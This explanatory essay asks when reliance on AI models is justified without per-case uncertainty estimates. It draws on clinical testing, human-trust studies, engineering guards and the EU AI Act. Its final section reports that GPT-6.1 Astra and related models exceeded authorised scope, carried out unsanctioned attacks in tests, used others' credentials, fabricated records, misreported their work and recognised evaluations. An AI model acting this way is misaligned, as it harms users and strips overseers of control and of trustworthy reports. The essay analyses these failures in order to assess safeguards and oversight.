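Doctors routinely rely on tests that don't report how uncertain the result is for each patient. Suppose a blood test detects 90% of ill patients and correctly clears 95% of healthy ones. A positive result is right 67% of the time if 10% of the patients tested are ill, but 27% of the time if 2% are. The doctor estimates the probability that a patient is ill by combining the test's average accuracy with what she knows about that patient's risk. On this view, a model that reads scans also needs only good average accuracy, not an uncertainty estimate for each patient.

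This works if the test's errors don't concentrate in patients whom the doctor can't identify. A model that misses 10% of ill patients at random can have the same average miss rate as one that misses everyone with a rare form of the disease, but with the second model, the doctor's calculation would be badly wrong for those patients. Blood tests can have such blind spots too, but doctors often know about them and confirm important results with a test that works differently.

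Adel and colleagues, at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, take a stricter view. They call any measurement without a stated uncertainty incomplete, and argue that a doctor can't make an informed decision about a test result unless its uncertainty is stated. That is too strong a claim about medicine. Doctors act sensibly on many results that carry no margin of error, and they can do so because someone else has measured the test's errors and keeps checking them.

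Thermocouples, which measure temperature through a voltage, drift when exposed to high temperatures. The laboratory developed one that contains a piece of metal with a known melting point. When the metal melts, the reading should equal that temperature, and any difference shows how far the instrument has drifted. A weekly run of fixed cases with known answers checks the clinic's models for drift in the same way.

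Averages can also justify a policy without any knowledge of individual cases. Waymo's injury record supports replacing average car trips with Waymo trips, even if the cars give no measure of uncertainty. Reliance therefore doesn't always need generalisation or a warning in each case. An average is enough if it measures the harm that matters and includes enough of the rare cases that cause it. Waymo's injury figures meet both conditions, but its figures for deaths don't yet.

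### Errors that no score can flag

A model can't flag an error if nothing in its calculations distinguishes it from a correct answer. Rudner and Toner explain that developers can't simply add "none of the above" to a classifier's answers, because they would need examples of everything that might fall into that category. Conformal prediction doesn't solve the problem either, because they say its standard assumption wouldn't hold in any of the applications they discuss where models are prone to fail and better uncertainty estimates would help. They conclude that users must allow for a confident model being wrong, and that uncertainty estimates can create a false sense of security.

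This could harm patients. In an invented example, the clinic's model makes 24 errors on 300 scans, and doctors who check every answer catch half of them, so 12 affect patients. The clinic then adds a warning score, and the doctors check only the 50 flagged scans. If the score is good, those scans contain 20 of the errors, and only the other 4 affect patients. If the score is unrelated to the errors, about 20 affect patients, more than the 12 without a score.

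This objection defeats any argument that treats a high confidence score as proof of a right answer, but the clinic can still justify using warnings to reduce errors because it can measure how many remain. A radiologist could read ten randomly chosen unflagged scans a week. Ten weeks of checks should find one or two errors if the error rate on unflagged scans is 1.6%, and about eight if it has risen to 8%. The audit can't find every silent error, but it shows whether they are common enough to matter.

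### What people do with a warning

A warning protects patients only if someone understands it and can do something better than accept the model's answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested the first condition with 301 people in the US. Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answers. In the main comparison, the models also explained their answers, and participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. They never saw the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. The table compares how well the participants' estimates and the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by the AUROC.

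| Model and task | Model's internal confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice exams | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple-choice exams | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal scores contained useful information about likely errors that was missing from their explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the answers were right. These models are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the figures don't show how people judge a current model on ordinary questions.

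In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were much less confident in an answer that began with "I am not sure" than in one that began with "I am sure", so they understood the warnings. But they were also more confident in longer explanations, even though these didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Yet when participants had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, matched wording didn't make their answers more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they followed the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had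 been right in 39%. A warning that an answer is doubtful is useful mainly to people who can find a better one, as a radiologist in a clinic usually can.

The confidence a model states in words may mislead even an expert. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which current models were overconfident on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, so a doctor would get the least warning on hard cases, where she most needs it. *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?*, a University of Colorado article (DeBonis, September 2026), reports that language models in health care don't say "I don't know" by default, although suitable interventions can make them better at it.

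Experiments with prediction sets are more encouraging. In a preregistered randomised trial in 2024, Cresswell and colleagues found that people made more accurate decisions with conformal sets, which grow when the model is unsure, than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. Dongping Zhang and colleagues found in the same year that the benefit depended on the task. For easy pictures, prediction sets were no better than showing the model's top answers, and sometimes worse. They helped people more with pictures unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small. Neither study tested doctors making decisions about patients.

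The largest medical trial in this area is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. In one group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read the images with the highest scores, and one read the rest. In the other group, two radiologists read every image, as is usual. In results published in 2025, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, and they did 44% fewer readings in the software group. This is strong evidence that a model can direct experts' attention well. It doesn't justify leaving cases to the model alone, because a radiologist still read every image and the score measured the risk of cancer, not the model's uncertainty.

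Expert review can also provide less protection than it seems to. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A radiologist who sees the model's answer first is therefore not an independent check on it. Radiologists would provide more protection if they recorded their own reading before seeing the model's.

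### Safeguards in place of trust

Bloomfield and Rushby would rather build a system that stays safe when the model is wrong. They distinguish three engineering strategies:

- *Fault avoidance* tries to ensure that a component doesn't go wrong.
- *Fault tolerance* detects an error and corrects it before it causes a failure.
- *Failure management* makes a failure harmless, as when a faulty train comes to a halt, and then restores normal service.

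They consider learned models too opaque for fault avoidance, so they recommend *guards*, simpler components that monitor a model's outputs and block dangerous ones. Several layers of guards provide *defence in depth*. A guard may contain a learned model, but simpler systems should then guard it, and so on until the last layer is conventional software that engineers can fully check.

A guard works very well when it can recognise a dangerous output without solving the model's task. For example, a clinic's appointment agent could be allowed to draft cancellations but not send them. Ordinary software can enforce that rule no matter how badly the agent misreads its instructions, so the clinic can prevent it from sending mistaken cancellations without knowing how often it makes such errors.

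Detecting a missed tumour is different, because the guard has to read the scan. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the same problem in self-driving cars, where a guard usually needs a learned model to perceive other vehicles. They suggest using components that work in different ways and limiting the system to narrow conditions, which for a clinic could mean the scanner and patient groups it has evidence for.

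Extra layers of checking, like extra members of an ensemble, help less if they fail together. Suppose the model is wrong on 8% of scans, one check catches 90% of its errors and a second check catches 90% of the rest. If the checks fail independently, 0.08% of scans end with an undetected error. But suppose one error in twenty comes from software that shrinks the image before either check receives it, so neither can detect the lesion. The undetected rate is then about 0.48%, six times as high. Failures can also arise between parts that each work as intended. For example, the model may correctly flag a scan on a Friday evening but send it to a queue that nobody reads until Monday.

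With safeguards in place, the clinic therefore needs less evidence about the model and more about the guards, the referral queue and the people who answer warnings. The argument's last premise should cover this whole arrangement and allow for cases in which good average performance is enough. Those changes make the premise hard to reject but weaken the conclusion. High-stakes use doesn't always need a model that reports its uncertainty accurately or learns well from little data, because a guard or well-tested average performance can sometimes replace either. Continued checking is still necessary, because a change in patients, equipment or software can make both the guard and the average unreliable.

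### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on *high-risk* systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring as well as AI in products that already need safety approval. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but developers can't use available methods to show before release that a system meets its main accuracy and robustness requirements.

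| What Article 15 asks for | What a provider can show |
|---|---|
| An appropriate level of accuracy | An error rate, with an interval, for cases like those in the test |
| Accuracy figures in the instructions for use | Figures from the provider's tests, which may not hold at a new site |
| Consistent performance throughout the system's lifetime | How earlier versions aged, and monitoring results after release |
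| As much resilience as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Results for the faults that the testers tried |

The Act sets no number for an "appropriate" level, which is reasonable for a law that covers both hiring software and medical devices. It leaves the provider to argue that an error rate is acceptable for a particular use. That argument can be no stronger than the evidence about rare cases where errors do serious harm.

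Article 15 allows backup systems and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, which fits Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, but it doesn't require calibrated confidence or a warning on doubtful cases. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, override it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The results from Dratsch and colleagues suggest that making radiologists aware of this tendency may not be enough, and that the order in which they see the evidence may also matter.

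These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which normally include medical software. Until then, clinics and manufacturers have to rely mainly on existing product rules and their own judgement, as US manufacturers do when they draw up an update plan.

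### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a language model it had planned to launch in October for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. The model had become better at complex tasks, but Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. It tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work.

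Both faults affect whether reliance is justified. A user who gives an agent a long task usually sees the result and the agent's account of the work, but not every step. If the account is false, the user gets no warning that the work needs checking. If the agent also exceeds its permissions, it can do damage that nobody looks for.

The two goals OpenAI was trying to balance can conflict. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the new model was less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task was finished. An agent that pushes through obstacles will complete more tasks, but some obstacles are limits that someone set on purpose. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks would reward the agent for getting past those limits too.

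Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra show how hard it is to measure whether a model stays within its scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, when given difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite ranking in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway.

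The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different. The institute also switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards, and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. But someone who had seen only OpenAI's figure of 0% would have been far too confident about how the model behaves outside that test. This is another example of distribution shift, caused by a change of task rather than a change of scanner.

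OpenAI accepts that it can't test a model in every situation and that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in ordinary use. It therefore also runs "auditor" agents that keep changing a task to provoke misbehaviour. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Such searches can show that a failure is possible, but not how often a typical user would encounter it, because they look for the worst cases.

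In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed it only after cutting the models off from the internet. This safeguard restricts the models without improving them. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in the commentator Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

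Zvi argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. That is plausible, but it isn't obvious in which direction the tests mislead. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing them.

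The decision on GPT-6.1 shows that a developer can hold back a more capable model because it is unreliable. It is much weaker evidence that the released successor is reliable enough for a particular use, especially since one of the two faults, incomplete reporting, persists in some form. If a clinic gave GPT-6.2 Astra access to its appointment system, ordinary software could compare the agent's reports with the system's own log of changes. This would catch an unreported cancellation regardless of the agent's confidence.
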